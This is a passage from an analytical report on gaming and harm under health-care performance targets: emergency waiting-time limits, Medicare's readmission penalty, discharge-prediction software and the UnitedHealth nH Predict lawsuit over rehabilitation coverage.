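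Hospitals also moved patients into short-stay units, where their time no longer counted towards the limit. One large urban hospital also counted as emergency patients those whom family doctors had referred and who went straight through to the unit. By 2012, 24% of its emergency patients had a recorded stay of under 15 minutes. Late that year the hospital reported that 97.8% of patients had met the limit, up from 55.5% before the target. Excluding the very short visits would have lowered the figure only to about 97%. The unit probably helped more by taking patients who were about to breach the limit because no ward bed was free.

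An earlier study by the same team, *New Zealand's emergency department target* (2017), added the hours patients spent in short-stay units back into their total stays. Total stays fell from 2008 to 2010 and then stopped falling at every hospital, while reported stays kept getting shorter through 2012. This matches the imaginary ward that removed its delays first, except that the later reductions in reported stays came from reclassifying patients and falsifying times. Two hospitals that started far below the target gamed little until new facilities brought them closer to it, so the worst performers were not the ones that gamed most.

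Tenbensel and colleagues attribute most of the gaming to senior managers. One hospital, where managers applied less pressure and some clinicians refused to take patients off the screen early, had still not met the target in 2012. The researchers did not measure harm to patients. They cite other work that credited the target with clear benefits, and say the real improvements came in its first 18 months, before the gaming intensified.

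### Fewer deaths under a gamed target

In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019) linked 24.7 million emergency visits in England to death records. They had no reliable waiting times from before the four-hour target and no exempt hospitals for comparison, so they used the bunching of waiting times around the limit. They fitted a smooth curve to waiting times well away from the limit, below 180 minutes and above 400, and used it to estimate when patients in between would have left without the target. Comparing the curve with the actual waiting times showed how many patients left sooner because of the target.

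Deaths needed an extra step. Patients who would otherwise have waited beyond four hours tend to be sicker, so moving them ahead of the limit raises mortality there even if their care doesn't change. The economists therefore calculated the mortality to expect from the new mix of patients alone, and subtracted it from what they observed:

$$\Delta = y_{\text{observed}} - \big[\rho\, y_{\text{early}} + (1-\rho)\, y_{\text{late}}\big]$$

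Here $\rho$ is the share of patients who would have left before four hours even without the target, and $y_{\text{early}}$ and $y_{\text{late}}$ are the death rates expected without the target among these early patients and the remaining late patients. In an invented example, if 80% of patients are early with a death rate of 2.5% and 20% are late with a rate of 4%, the expected overall rate without the target is 2.8%. An observed rate of 2.4% would mean that the target had cut the death rate by 0.4 percentage points.

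Gruber and colleagues found that the waiting-time target cut deaths within 30 days by 0.4 percentage points, or 14%, among the patients it affected. Those patients also spent 21 fewer minutes in the emergency department on average. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2023), the journal version of the study, reports the same 14% reduction. The target also distorted care. Doctors ordered more tests and admitted 12% more patients, but the researchers found no significant increase in inpatient days or procedures, so many of the extra admissions were probably made just to meet the target. The extra admissions raised government payments to hospitals for inpatient care by about 5%.

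The fall in deaths seems to have come from shorter waits rather than extra admissions. Deaths fell most for the most severe diagnoses, where the target cut waits by more than for other diagnoses but did not raise admissions by more. When wards were full, the target led to fewer extra admissions but cut waits by about as much as usual, and the fall in deaths was no smaller. HealthExec's *Patients waiting 5-plus hours in the ED before hospital admission* reports a separate study of over 5 million patients in England, which found one extra death for every 82 patients whose admission was delayed to between six and eight hours after arrival. That study was observational too, and patients who wait longest may differ from the rest in ways the records don't show.

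The 14% estimate assumes that the patients whom doctors hurried along were typical of everyone who would have waited past four hours. If doctors chose patients with better prospects, the estimate overstates the lives saved. Gruber and colleagues tested for this and found no difference in age or predicted mortality. The hurried patients had slightly worse medical histories, which would make the estimate too low. But age, sex, history and arrival by ambulance together explained only 6% of the variation in deaths, and doctors at the bedside see much more than these. The reduction in deaths within a year was also smaller, at about 3%. The method holds staffing and computer systems fixed, so it leaves out whatever the target achieved by making hospitals improve them.

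Earlier English research is no more settled. One national analysis of the years 2002 to 2007 found no dysfunctional effects, but *Implementing performance improvement in New Zealand emergency departments* points out that it relied only on deaths and admissions and conflicted with other reports on the same data. National statistics can also miss gaming that varies between hospitals. Still, the English results suggest that a cluster of departures at the time limit is not proof of harm. The cluster shows that staff were responding to the limit, which apparently saved some patients' lives.

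### How the readmission penalty works

The US government established the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program in March 2010 and began penalising hospitals in October 2012. Medicare counts unplanned readmissions, for any cause, within 30 days of discharge among a hospital's patients aged 65 and over. It compares the hospital's readmission rate with the rate expected given the patients' age, sex and other illnesses. A hospital with too many readmissions loses a percentage of its Medicare payments for all inpatient care, not only for the patients who came back (*Association between Medicare’s Hospital Readmission Reduction Program and readmission rates across hospitals*). The maximum penalty is 3%, according to the trade publication Healthcare Dive.

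The programme first covered heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia. By 2025 it also covered chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a lung disease), coronary bypass surgery, and hip and knee replacement, but it still counted only inpatient readmissions (Pyakuryal, Pudasainee and colleagues, 2025, *Emergency Department and Observation Revisits and the Hospital Readmission Reduction Program*). Until 2018 the penalties did not account for patients' poverty or other social circumstances.

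A death at home does not count as a readmission, so a patient who dies there 12 days after discharge affects the readmission rate in the same way as one who recovers. It was therefore urgent to find out whether deaths had risen.

### Did the programme cost lives?

The most alarming figures are for heart failure. *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program Implementation With Readmission and Mortality* (Gupta, Allen and colleagues, 2018) covers 115,245 Medicare patients at 416 sites in a clinical registry. From the years before the programme to the years with penalties, risk-adjusted readmissions within 30 days fell from 20.0% to 18.4%, while deaths rose from 7.2% to 8.6% within 30 days and from 31.3% to 36.3% within a year.

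A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the programme's effects from those of other changes in the same period, so the apparent proxy failure in these numbers may have another explanation. For example, hospitals were admitting fewer people with heart failure by the end of the period. If doctors were treating the milder cases elsewhere, the remaining inpatients would have been more likely to die under any policy.

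Wadhera, Maddox and colleagues (2018), in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality Among Medicare Beneficiaries*, accounted for earlier trends by dividing 8.3 million hospitalisations into four 30-month periods, two before the programme was announced and two after. Deaths within 30 days of discharge for heart failure had already risen by 0.27 percentage points between the first two periods. They rose by 0.49 points after the announcement and by another 0.52 once penalties began, each a little over 0.2 points more than the earlier rise. Pneumonia deaths also rose faster than before, but deaths after heart attacks fell once the programme was announced.

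Most of the increase for heart failure and pneumonia came from patients who died without returning to hospital. This could mean that hospitals were turning away people who needed a bed, as some feared, but it could equally mean that dying patients preferred to stay at home. When Wadhera and colleagues counted deaths within 45 days of admission, they found no significant increase linked to the penalties for any of the three conditions.

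The starting point for counting deaths matters, as it did in the 1980s, because deaths can move from the ward to the weeks after discharge without the total rising. Unadjusted figures for 2006 and 2014 in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality* (Khera, Dharmarajan and colleagues, 2018) show this shift. The columns don't add up exactly because each measure excludes slightly different patients.

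| Condition | Readmission within 30 days | Death in hospital | Death within 30 days of discharge | Death in either period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 18.9% → 16.0% | 10.4% → 9.7% | 7.4% → 7.0% | 17.9% → 15.0% |
| Heart failure | 23.0% → 21.4% | 4.3% → 3.5% | 7.4% → 9.2% | 12.7% → 13.6% |
| Pneumonia | 17.4% → 16.5% | 5.3% → 4.0% | 7.6% → 8.6% | About 13.2%, unchanged |

A shift in deaths from the hospital to the period after discharge could account for the whole rise in post-discharge deaths among pneumonia patients, but only about half the rise among heart failure patients. Something else, such as sicker patients or worse care, must explain the rest.

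Khera and colleagues then tested whether the risk-adjusted trend changed when the policy did. Heart-failure deaths after discharge were rising by 0.004 percentage points a month before the announcement, by 0.010 after it and by 0.006 under the penalties. Neither change in slope was statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that they had no evidence of harm. But their estimate is imprecise, and the slope could have steepened by as much as 0.015 points a month after the announcement. Over the next 30 months, that upper limit would average out at about 0.22 points, the same as the disputed excess that Wadhera and colleagues reported.

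One way to remove national trends is to compare hospitals that Medicare penalised with those it did not. *Thirty-Day Postdischarge Mortality Among Black and White Patients 65 Years and Older* (Huckfeldt, Escarce and colleagues, 2019) compared 2,210 penalised hospitals with 1,053 others, measuring how far death rates departed from a projection of their earlier trend. Among white patients with heart failure, death rates in the penalty period exceeded the projection by 0.71 percentage points at penalised hospitals and 0.55 at the others. The 0.16-point difference is too small to distinguish from chance.

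That result would show that the programme did no harm only if the programme had not affected the other hospitals. But every eligible hospital faced the threat of a penalty, and some may have avoided one because they worked hardest to prevent readmissions. If that work led to deaths, subtracting the deaths at those hospitals also subtracts part of the harm. In a before-and-after study, changes that would have happened anyway can look like effects of the programme, while a comparison between hospitals can miss a harm they all share. More data of the same kind won't resolve the disagreement, because every eligible hospital was under the same pressure.

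Comparing Black and white patients with heart failure tests more directly whether blocked readmissions killed people. Readmissions fell by about 1.5 points more among Black patients than among white patients at the same hospitals, so if the theory were right, deaths among Black patients should have risen more. They did not rise significantly above the projection. The estimate is imprecise enough to allow a rise as large as the one among white patients, but it does not support the simplest version of the theory. Earlier research that Khera and colleagues cite does not support it either, since hospitals that reduced readmissions also tended to see deaths fall.

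### How far did readmissions really fall?

The programme's success also looks smaller once changes in diagnosis coding are taken into account. Researchers usually report risk-adjusted readmission rates. As with the standardised mortality ratio, Khera and colleagues divided the observed rate by the expected rate, then multiplied the result by the average rate for the whole period. The expected rate depends on the illnesses listed in patients' records. From 2011 Medicare let hospitals submit 25 diagnosis codes with each claim instead of 10, so the same patient could appear sicker in the records. If 20% of patients return in both years but the extra codes raise the expected rate from 20% to 21%, the adjusted rate falls from 20% to about 19% with no change in patients' health. According to *Readmissions and costs among younger and older adults for targeted conditions*, accounting for the new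 codes removes 48% of the apparent decline for the programme's conditions.

Codes can't explain the fall in the unadjusted rates in the table above. But the same paper cites another possible cause, a general decline in hospital admissions. When people go into hospital less often for any reason, fewer will happen to return within 30 days of a discharge.

Coding also complicates the dispute over deaths. Unadjusted deaths after discharge for heart failure rose by 1.8 points in Khera's data, while the adjusted trends add up to a rise of only about 0.7 points. The adjustment attributes the difference to sicker patients. If some of that sickness existed only in the additional codes, the adjusted figures understate the rise in deaths. Hospitals kept recording more severe illness. *Trends in Diagnosis Related Groups for Inpatient Admissions* describes a shift towards the highest-severity billing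 categories between 2012 and 2016, most notable in heart failure, chronic lung disease and pneumonia, without a consistent rise in patients' other illnesses. Hospitals are also paid more for those categories, so the readmission penalty was at most one motive.

The official readmission measure doesn't count patients who return only for an emergency visit or an observation stay, which Medicare bills as outpatient care. Pyakuryal and colleagues examined 76,936 admissions for the six conditions at a Milwaukee hospital network between 2015 and 2023. Patients returned within 30 days 11,633 times, and 20% of these returns were emergency visits and 7.5% were observation stays. Patients returned after 15% of admissions, but the official measure would count returns after only 11%. The study covers one network and doesn't break the numbers down by year, so it can't show that hospitals moved patients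 into these categories to avoid penalties. Lines notes that observation stays have become longer and more common across the United States, partly because hospitals are trying to keep readmission figures down, but also because of bed shortages and ordinary medical caution.

### Harm, gaming and benefit

The evidence of harm is strongest for fixed payment, though the harm fell on a minority of patients at a time when patients in general were doing better. New Zealand's target led to real improvement and then gaming, with no measured harm to patients. England's target probably saved lives despite the placeholder admissions. For discharge before noon, gaming is suspected but not established. The readmission programme was less successful than reported, and it may have harmed people with heart failure, but the studies cannot settle this.

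The difference may be partly due to what each number measures. Shortening a patient's time in the emergency department by an hour usually means they are treated an hour sooner, so even staff who care only about meeting a time target will help some patients. But readmission is often the treatment a patient needs, and a hospital can lower its readmission count by withholding it.

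## Do tools that predict discharge dates send patients home too early?

Discharge software gives staff an estimate of when each patient will leave, whereas waiting-time targets and readmission penalties put pressure on the whole hospital. Evaluations at two American hospital networks reported that patients spent fewer days in hospital after staff began using such software. The evaluations could not show whether patients went home too early, because the researchers did not compare readmissions or deaths before and after the software was introduced.

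### From the record to the ward

*A systematic literature review of predicting patient discharges* (Pahlevani, Taghavi and Vanberkel, 2024) found 101 papers from 2002 to 2022 on predicting when patients will leave, how many will leave or where they will go. Far fewer papers describe what happened when a hospital used the predictions. Na, Villalobos Carballo and colleagues (2023) do so in *Patient Outcome Predictions Improve Operations at a Large Hospital Network*. They built a tool for the seven hospitals of Hartford HealthCare in Connecticut, and by April 2023 more than 200 doctors, nurses and case managers were using it.

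At midnight a program copies data on every inpatient from the electronic records. The data include age, diagnoses, vital signs, laboratory results, doctors' orders and previous admissions, as well as facts unrelated to the patient, such as the day of the week. A model made of many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it, estimates the probability that the patient will leave within 24 hours and within 48 hours. Other models estimate the risk of death, the need for intensive care and where the patient will probably go after discharge. Staff see the results when they review their patients in the morning. A green alert marks patients likely to leave soon, and a red one marks those whose risk of death is high or has changed sharply. The doctor still decides who goes home, but a case manager can use the alert to seek a nursing facility's approval or order equipment for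 the patient's home.

The developers first set the probability that triggers a green alert at 0.5. In a test on past records from the main hospital, the alerts caught 60% of the patients who left within 48 hours, and 70% of flagged patients did leave in that time. After three months of use, the medical team wanted to identify more potential discharges, so the developers lowered the threshold to 0.4 for the 48-hour prediction and 0.25 for the 24-hour one. The alerts then caught 75% of departures, but only 62% of flagged patients left within the predicted time. For every 100 patients who left, the number of flagged patients who stayed longer rose from about 26 to about 46. A doctor can ignore these alerts more easily than a prediction from the insurer paying for the care, such as one made by the nH Predict algorithm. But a busy doctor may sometimes go along with an alert, and the lower threshold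 produces more of them.

### Leaving is not the same as being ready

The Hartford model was trained to predict whether a patient would leave the hospital alive within 24 or 48 hours. The developers did not count deaths or moves to a hospice as discharges, and they excluded patients who left against medical advice. These choices make the label cleaner, but it still doesn't record when a patient became well enough to leave. A patient leaves once she is well enough, a doctor has signed the papers and she has somewhere to go, and the discharge time shows only when the last of these happened.

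Canadian hospitals use the term "alternative level of care" for patients who no longer need acute treatment but can't yet leave. *Developing a decision support tool to predict delayed discharge from hospitals* (Pahlevani, Rajabi and colleagues, 2025) used records from Nova Scotia to identify such patients at admission. Delayed discharge is also a problem in England. *Concurrent prediction of in-hospital mortality and length of stay* (Wei, Gay and colleagues, 2025) trained and tested models on three years of records from Oxford's hospitals, including 154,849 emergency admissions. For emergency patients, the area under the curve (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) for predicting the remaining stay fell from 0.80 on the day after admission to 0.65 after a week, because discharge after a long stay often depends on social care.

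Scoring predictions against the actual discharge date makes it hard to say whether a model is better than a doctor. When Oxford clinicians predicted discharge dates for emergency patients, 54% of the dates were too early and only 21% were right, and the model did better. But suppose a patient is fit to leave on Tuesday and waits until Friday for a carer. A model that predicted Friday would be scored as right, and a clinician who predicted Tuesday as wrong. Friday is the more useful date for planning beds, but someone deciding whether the patient still needs a hospital needs to know about Tuesday.

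Waiting for social care makes the recorded discharge date later than the date a patient is ready to leave, but crowding can make it earlier. The Oxford models include hospital occupancy as an input. This is sensible in a forecast, since staff may discharge patients sooner when beds are short, but crowding doesn't make patients recover faster. If staff read the predicted probability of discharge as a measure of fitness, they would mistake a rise caused by crowding for recovery.

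Checking the tool's accuracy after launch won't expose this mistake. If a green alert leads a doctor to send a patient home within 48 hours, the alert counts as correct, no matter how ill the patient was.

### The 0.67 days in Connecticut

Na and colleagues measured the tool's effect by comparing 15 hospital units that had fully adopted it with 12 that had not, from mid-January to mid-April in three successive years.

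| Mean stay (days) | 2021, no tool | 2022, pilot in 5 of the 15 units | 2023, full use in all 15 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 units that adopted the tool | 4.76 | 5.10 | 4.98 |
| 12 comparison units | 4.96 | 5.40 | 5.85 |

The estimate is the change in the first group minus the change in the second:

$$(4.98-4.76)-(5.85-4.96)=0.22-0.89=-0.67$$

Stays in the units with the tool were therefore longer in 2023 than in 2021. The 0.67-day reduction is relative to how long they would have been if they had grown as fast as stays in the comparison units. With 2022 as the starting year, the reduction is 0.57 days.

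The network did not assign the tool to units at random. It chose the first three hospitals after the pilot partly for their "appetite for experimentation", and such hospitals might have shortened stays without the tool. But a few doctors in the comparison units also used the predictions, which would make the estimate too small. Na and colleagues add that a handful of very long stays could have shifted the averages.

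The savings are projected from the 49,424 patients the 15 units treat each year. Shortening each stay by 0.67 days would free about 33,000 bed-days. At $1,661 a day, that would save $55 million if the beds stayed empty. If new patients filled them all, the hospitals could treat about 6,650 more people and earn an extra $72 million. The $55 million estimate assumes that the days removed cost as much as an average day, although patients usually need less treatment just before they leave.

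Na and colleagues examined readmissions, but only in records from January to April 2022, before the models went into daily use. Among patients who left the hospital, those the model would have flagged green 48 hours earlier had a 30-day readmission rate 3.07 percentage points lower than the rest. The model evidently identifies patients who are doing well. But the patients a discharge tool could harm are those a doctor would have kept in hospital without the alert. The 2022 records can't show what happens to them, because doctors made all of those discharge decisions without seeing an alert.

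The developers evaluated their own tool. For the period after launch, they compared only length of stay, and they left out patients who died in hospital or went to a hospice. Detecting a small rise in deaths after discharge would also take far more patients than detecting a change in length of stay. The 0.67 days could all be time that patients would have spent waiting for paperwork, or some of it could be recovery time.

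### A payment benchmark as the label

Virtua Health in New Jersey trained its model to predict Medicare's typical length of stay for each patient's billing group, a label even further from readiness for discharge. Medicare calculates this benchmark as a geometric mean so that a few very long stays don't distort it. Mahyoub, Dougherty and colleagues (2024), in *Development and validation of a machine learning model*, chose it because the hospital wanted fewer "excess days" beyond the benchmark. Even a perfectly accurate model would therefore predict only how long a typical Medicare patient in that billing group stays.

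The program predicts each patient's discharge date once, 18 hours after admission. It uses age, sex, marital status, complaints, known medical problems and details of the admission, but no vital signs or laboratory results. It never revises the prediction, so a patient who develops pneumonia on the third day keeps her original predicted date.

Excess days at Virtua fell by 13,883 (19%) between 2022 and 2023, the model's first year. Virtua introduced other technology at the same time and had no comparison group, so the model's share of the reduction is unknown. Mahyoub and colleagues, who work for Virtua, checked the accuracy of 52,885 predictions made after the launch. They did not report how many patients were readmitted or died, and they call for research on patient outcomes.

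One result suggests that the tool may not lead staff to discharge patients too early. When stays of five days or more were counted as five, clinicians' first estimates averaged 1.22 days below the benchmark, while the tool's averaged 0.12 days below. On average, the tool gave staff a later date than they had first chosen.

### What patients gain from leaving sooner

A shorter stay is not evidence of harm. Mahyoub and colleagues cite studies that link long stays to infections, pressure ulcers and poor nutrition. Patients who spend weeks in bed also lose strength. Some of these links exist partly because problems such as infections lengthen stays. But a patient who no longer needs hospital care gains nothing by remaining exposed to these risks.

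Patients waiting for a bed also benefit, since longer waits for admission were associated with more deaths in the English study of emergency patients. If the extra patients Hartford's hospitals could admit would otherwise have waited in an emergency department, the tool might save some of their lives, a benefit that a study of discharged patients alone would miss.

A hospital can also use forecasts without hurrying anyone. *Toward Real-Time Discharge Volume Predictions in Multisite Health Care Systems* (Acosta-Perez, Boutilier and colleagues, 2025) uses data from UW Health in Wisconsin to study forecasts of how many patients will leave. A hospital that expects too few departures can send less complex patients to a neighbouring hospital. The date patients actually leave is the right label for this purpose.

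### Predicting readmission instead

Researchers at Georgia State University and their medical colleagues built a tool that estimates how likely a surgical patient is to be readmitted within 30 days if she goes home today. This risk is more closely tied to recovery than a predicted discharge date is. The tool recommends discharge only when even a cautious estimate of the risk is 10% below the usual rate for the operation.

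In *Fit as a Fiddle or Sick as a Dog*, Cox, Leeds and colleagues tested a discharge tool on 38 medical students. Each student looked after eight patients, four eager to go home and four reluctant. Actors played the patients, using the records of real people recovering from major abdominal surgery. Only some students saw the tool's advice. Students earned $15 for every patient they discharged who did not come back.

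Patients stayed 8.06 days on average with the tool and 8.84 without it. In an earlier experiment with 47 participants and no actors, the averages were 6.6 days with the tool and 7.6 without. Patients whom the actors played as reluctant to leave stayed about two days longer than those played as eager, a bigger difference than the software made. Students were also cautious, nearly always following advice to keep a patient but following advice to discharge only 58% of the time for eager patients and 38% for reluctant ones.

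The patients were actors who could not really be readmitted, so a random draw decided each simulated readmission, using the probability from the tool's own model. The experiment can therefore test whether people follow the model, but not whether the model is right. With the tool, high-risk patients had about 80% lower odds of simulated readmission, but the result was only borderline (p = 0.10), and other patients showed no clear effect. The comparison also holds length of stay fixed, so it leaves out any readmissions caused by earlier discharge. By the study's estimates, shortening a stay from 8.84 to 8.06 days would raise the odds of readmission by roughly 30%. The team's previous experiments with virtual patients did find significant reductions in both length of stay and readmissions.

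Cox and colleagues argue that the tool may help prevent premature discharge. Without it, a patient's eagerness to leave almost doubled the odds of discharge on days when the model classed her as not ready. With it, eagerness made no difference. But their simpler agreement rates don't fit this argument well. Students without the tool never discharged an eager patient when its advice would have been against discharge, while students who saw that advice overrode it about 11% of the time. The difference could be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that the tool keeps doctors from discharging patients too early.

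### Putting a price on a failed discharge

Some software recommends discharges instead of predicting them. *Optimal discharge of patients from intensive care* (Lejarza, Calvert and colleagues, 2021) describes one such policy, designed at the company Dascena using records from a Boston hospital. The researchers sorted patients' measurements into 400 health states and counted how often patients moved from one state to another within 12 hours. For each state, the program recommends either discharging the patient or keeping her in intensive care for another 12 hours, which adds a penalty of 1. If she dies or returns to intensive care within 30 days of discharge, the discharge counts as a failure and adds a separate penalty.

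The size of that penalty decides who leaves. Let $F$ be the total cost of a failure, $p$ the risk of failure if the patient leaves now, and $p'$ the risk if she leaves 12 hours later. If those are the only two choices, and costs count equally whenever they fall, keeping her is worthwhile when

$$F\,(p-p')>1.$$

Suppose another 12 hours would reduce a patient's risk from 12% to 10%. If a failure costs 40, the benefit of waiting is 0.8 and she leaves. If it costs 60, the benefit is 1.2 and she stays, although her condition is exactly the same. These two costs, equivalent to 20 and 30 days of intensive care, match two settings that Lejarza and colleagues tested. (They list them as 2 and 3, but their penalty recurs every 12 hours and shrinks by 5% each time, so it adds up to 20 times as much.)

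With no penalty, the program discharged everyone. At the lower of the two penalty settings, it shortened the average stay by 0.88 days compared with the doctors' decisions and reduced failed discharges by 2.00 percentage points. At the higher setting, failed discharges fell by 2.83 points, but the average stay grew by 2.4 days. Other policies also allow longer stays. Lejarza and colleagues describe a model by Shi and colleagues (2021) that lowered readmission risk from 32% to 28% by extending the average stay from 3.33 to 3.55 days. A policy by Chan and colleagues (2012) discharges the least critical patient, and only when a new arrival needs the bed.

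The Dascena results come from off-policy evaluation, which uses records of patients treated under one policy to estimate how another would perform. When the program would have discharged a patient earlier than the doctors did, the researchers simulated what would have happened next from the outcomes of other patients in the same health state. But doctors may have discharged those other patients because of something the 400 states don't capture, in which case the simulation understates the risk. The researchers also counted deaths in hospital as failures, but this only partly guards against the problem.

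Lejarza and colleagues also ran the program on patients who had died in hospital. It would have discharged some of them during a brief improvement, before a rapid decline, because its decision is based on a patient's current state and not her history. This is the clearest example of software recommending a premature discharge, but it happened in a simulation, so no patient was sent home. They call the policy a proof of concept and suggest a short period of observation before anyone acts on its recommendations.

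### Deployments and tests in 2025 and 2026

More recent work has added little evidence about safety. The Oxford study only compared predictions with past records. *Thirty-Day Readmission Risk Stratification at Hospital Discharge* (Po, Huang and colleagues, 2026) developed and tested a readmission model on about 42,000 records from one hospital in Taiwan, but the model did not trigger any care. The paper notes that ranking patients by risk does not identify who would benefit from a particular kind of help.

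Even a tool in daily use may have little influence. In 2017, motivated by Medicare's readmission penalty, Duke University Hospital introduced a readmission score that marks patients red, yellow or green. *Learning From the Adoption of a Readmission Clinical Decision Support Tool* (Sperber, Haas and colleagues, 2026) reports on three workshops with five to ten clinicians each. Many staff did not know the score existed. Training had lapsed with staff turnover and the pandemic, and case managers who had learned the warning signs no longer needed the alert. The study did not measure patient outcomes, but it suggests that installing a tool is poor evidence that it changed discharges.

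In October 2026, the nonprofit health system Sentara announced that it was using AI to help with patient monitoring and discharges. According to Williamsburg Yorktown Daily's *Sentara hospitals are using AI to help monitor patients, determine discharge timelines* (2026), all 12 of its hospitals use a system called Regard, which helps doctors and case managers work through charts and monitoring notes. MedCity News' *Sentara Health Scales Its Use of Regard’s AI Following Strong ROI* (2025) had reported the rollout, which followed a three-year pilot, more than a year earlier and described Regard as a tool for chart review and discharge summaries. It therefore seems closer to a paperwork aid than to a model that predicts a discharge date. Sentara's chief health information officer, Joseph Evans, said Regard had consistently improved patient safety, but that is a customer's judgement rather than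 a measured rate of readmission or death.

Regard can also make stays look shorter without sending anyone home sooner. In Healthcare Innovation's *Sentara Health Sees ROI From AI-Based Chart Review in Its Hospitals*, an interviewee explains that the software helps doctors record a more specific diagnosis, such as "acute on chronic systolic heart failure" instead of "congestive heart failure". The new diagnosis may well be more accurate, but it can also raise the hospital's payment and its patients' expected length of stay. Actual stays then look shorter by comparison, just as extra diagnosis codes made readmission rates look lower.

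Some vendors now sell both functions together. In November 2026, Ambience Healthcare launched a set of hospital tools that includes one called Discharge Readiness. *Ambience Healthcare Launches Care Orchestration Suite to Lift Case Mix Index* (Pennic, 2026) reports two headline results: 59% more recorded diagnoses of a certain kind and a 6.5% rise in one customer's case mix index, which uses billing codes to measure how complex and costly a hospital's patients are. Neither figure measures whether patients are well enough to leave when the software marks them as ready.

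## Did an insurer's length-of-stay algorithm cut rehabilitation short?

Insurers also forecast how long patients will need care. Since November 2023, patients and their families have been suing the insurer UnitedHealth Group, alleging that it used a forecasting tool, nH Predict, to stop paying for rehabilitation too early. News reports based on internal documents indicate that managers judged staff on how closely patients' stays matched the forecasts. How much necessary care patients lost as a result, if any, is still unknown.

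The patients belong to Medicare Advantage plans, in which private insurers provide Medicare benefits under contract with the government. The government pays the insurer a set amount per member, so the insurer saves money on every day of care it doesn't cover. The disputed care takes place in skilled nursing facilities, where people go after a hospital stay for daily nursing or therapy. In traditional Medicare, the average payment for such a stay was $16,000 in 2023, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care*. Some stays last longer than patients need, and the government expects these plans to control unnecessary care. A shorter stay therefore doesn't prove harm here, just as it didn't in hospitals.

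### From forecast to denial

The developer of nH Predict, naviHealth, began managing post-acute care for UnitedHealth's members in July 2019, and UnitedHealth bought the company in May 2020. According to The Hospitalist's summary of the plaintiffs' complaint, the tool compares a patient's diagnosis, age and living situation with the records of 6 million other patients, then estimates a length of stay and a target discharge date. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) lists further estimates, including how much function the patient may regain, how much help they will need at home and how likely they are to return to hospital.

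According to the memorandum, a care coordinator, such as a nurse or physical therapist, follows each patient's stay and uses the forecast to help choose dates for reviewing whether the patient still qualifies for coverage. At each review, the coordinator collects records from the facility and either approves more days or refers the case to a medical director, who is a physician. The medical director, unlike the coordinator, can deny coverage if the patient no longer needs daily skilled care that only a facility can practically provide. NaviHealth has about 1,500 coordinators who review stays in progress, another 460 who handle requests for admission, and about 122 medical directors.

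A length-of-stay forecast can affect who loses coverage even if a physician makes every denial without seeing the forecast. The medical director sees only the cases that coordinators refer, at the time they refer them. Suppose two patients are recovering equally slowly, but one has a forecast of 14 days and the other of 21. If the coordinator schedules their reviews to match the forecasts, the first patient faces a possible denial a week earlier.

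### The 1% target

Gene Lokken, whose estate is the lead plaintiff, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (Potter, 2026) reports that UnitedHealth covered about 19 days of rehabilitation and that his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. In *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents*, the plaintiffs' lawyers (Riebel, Asp and colleagues, 2026) describe several other patients whose coverage ended after one to three weeks. They argue that the similar stories suggest the cutoffs were systematic. But the lawyers selected these plaintiffs, and strict human reviewers could have stopped coverage after similar periods. A better test would be to compare the date each patient's coverage ended with the date the tool had forecast.

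The plaintiffs also allege that naviHealth called the forecasts recommendations but treated them as binding, and that it disciplined or dismissed employees who departed from them. The main public evidence for this is *UnitedHealth Pushed Employees to Follow an Algorithm to Cut Off Medicare Patients' Rehab Care*, published by the health news outlet STAT in November 2023. An Ars Technica article reproduced by the AI Incident Database summarises the internal documents STAT obtained. In 2022 naviHealth told case managers to keep nursing-home stays within 3% of the algorithm's projection, and in 2023 it narrowed the margin to 1%. Case managers who missed the target faced discipline or dismissal. One told STAT that naviHealth had fired her for missing it and for falling behind on paperwork.

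For a 16-day forecast, a 1% margin is just under four hours. Hardly any individual stay could match the forecast that closely unless someone influenced its length. However, *Denied by AI*, STAT's entry in the Online Journalism Awards, describes the 1% as an overall target, which suggests that naviHealth applied it to an average across patients. That would put much less pressure on each decision, depending on how many patients the average covered.

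### UnitedHealth's reply

UnitedHealth denies that naviHealth uses the tool or its reports to refuse care. In its February 2026 memorandum, the company says that only medical directors deny coverage, and that they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict. It says coordinators stopped using the tool in May 2023 for prior authorisation, the approval an insurer requires before care begins. They still use it to plan discharges and to help schedule reviews of stays in progress, although the company says the schedule ultimately depends on their clinical judgement. An earlier statement, in KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care*, described the predicted lengths of stay as "estimates only". The article also noted that naviHealth's website advertised savings to insurers.

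At least one case casts some doubt on this account. Ross and Herman, reporting for STAT, obtained records in which a naviHealth medical director cited a forecast stay of 16.6 days when asserting that a patient named Walter had recovered enough for her coverage to end. Walter belonged to another insurer's plan, and the director could have cited the forecast without basing the decision on it. Still, the director was supposed to judge her condition independently and had seen the forecast.

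UnitedHealth also resisted handing over the metrics it uses to evaluate coordinators. It argued that because coordinators don't deny coverage, their metrics couldn't show whether medical directors relied on the tool. That is a fair answer to the claim that an algorithm replaced physicians, but it doesn't address the concern that pressure on coordinators leads them to refer patients for possible denial sooner.

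### How an average becomes a limit

A forecast that is right on average can still cut care short when it becomes a target for each stay. In an invented example, five patients are each forecast to stay 16 days but need 8, 11, 15, 20 and 26 days, which average 16. If their coordinator has to prevent anyone from staying beyond the forecast, the last two patients lose 4 and 10 days of care. The others leave when they have recovered, and the average stay falls to 13.2 days.

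The loss depends on how much patients differ. Let $N$ be the number of days a patient needs and $f$ the forecast. If $N$ follows a normal distribution with mean $f$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the average loss per patient is

$$E[\max(N-f,\,0)] = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.4\,\sigma.$$

With a standard deviation of 8 days, patients lose 3.2 days on average. Only the half who need longer than the forecast lose any days, and they lose an average of 6.4. The harm comes from using the average as a limit, and correcting for bias wouldn't help because the forecast in this example has none.

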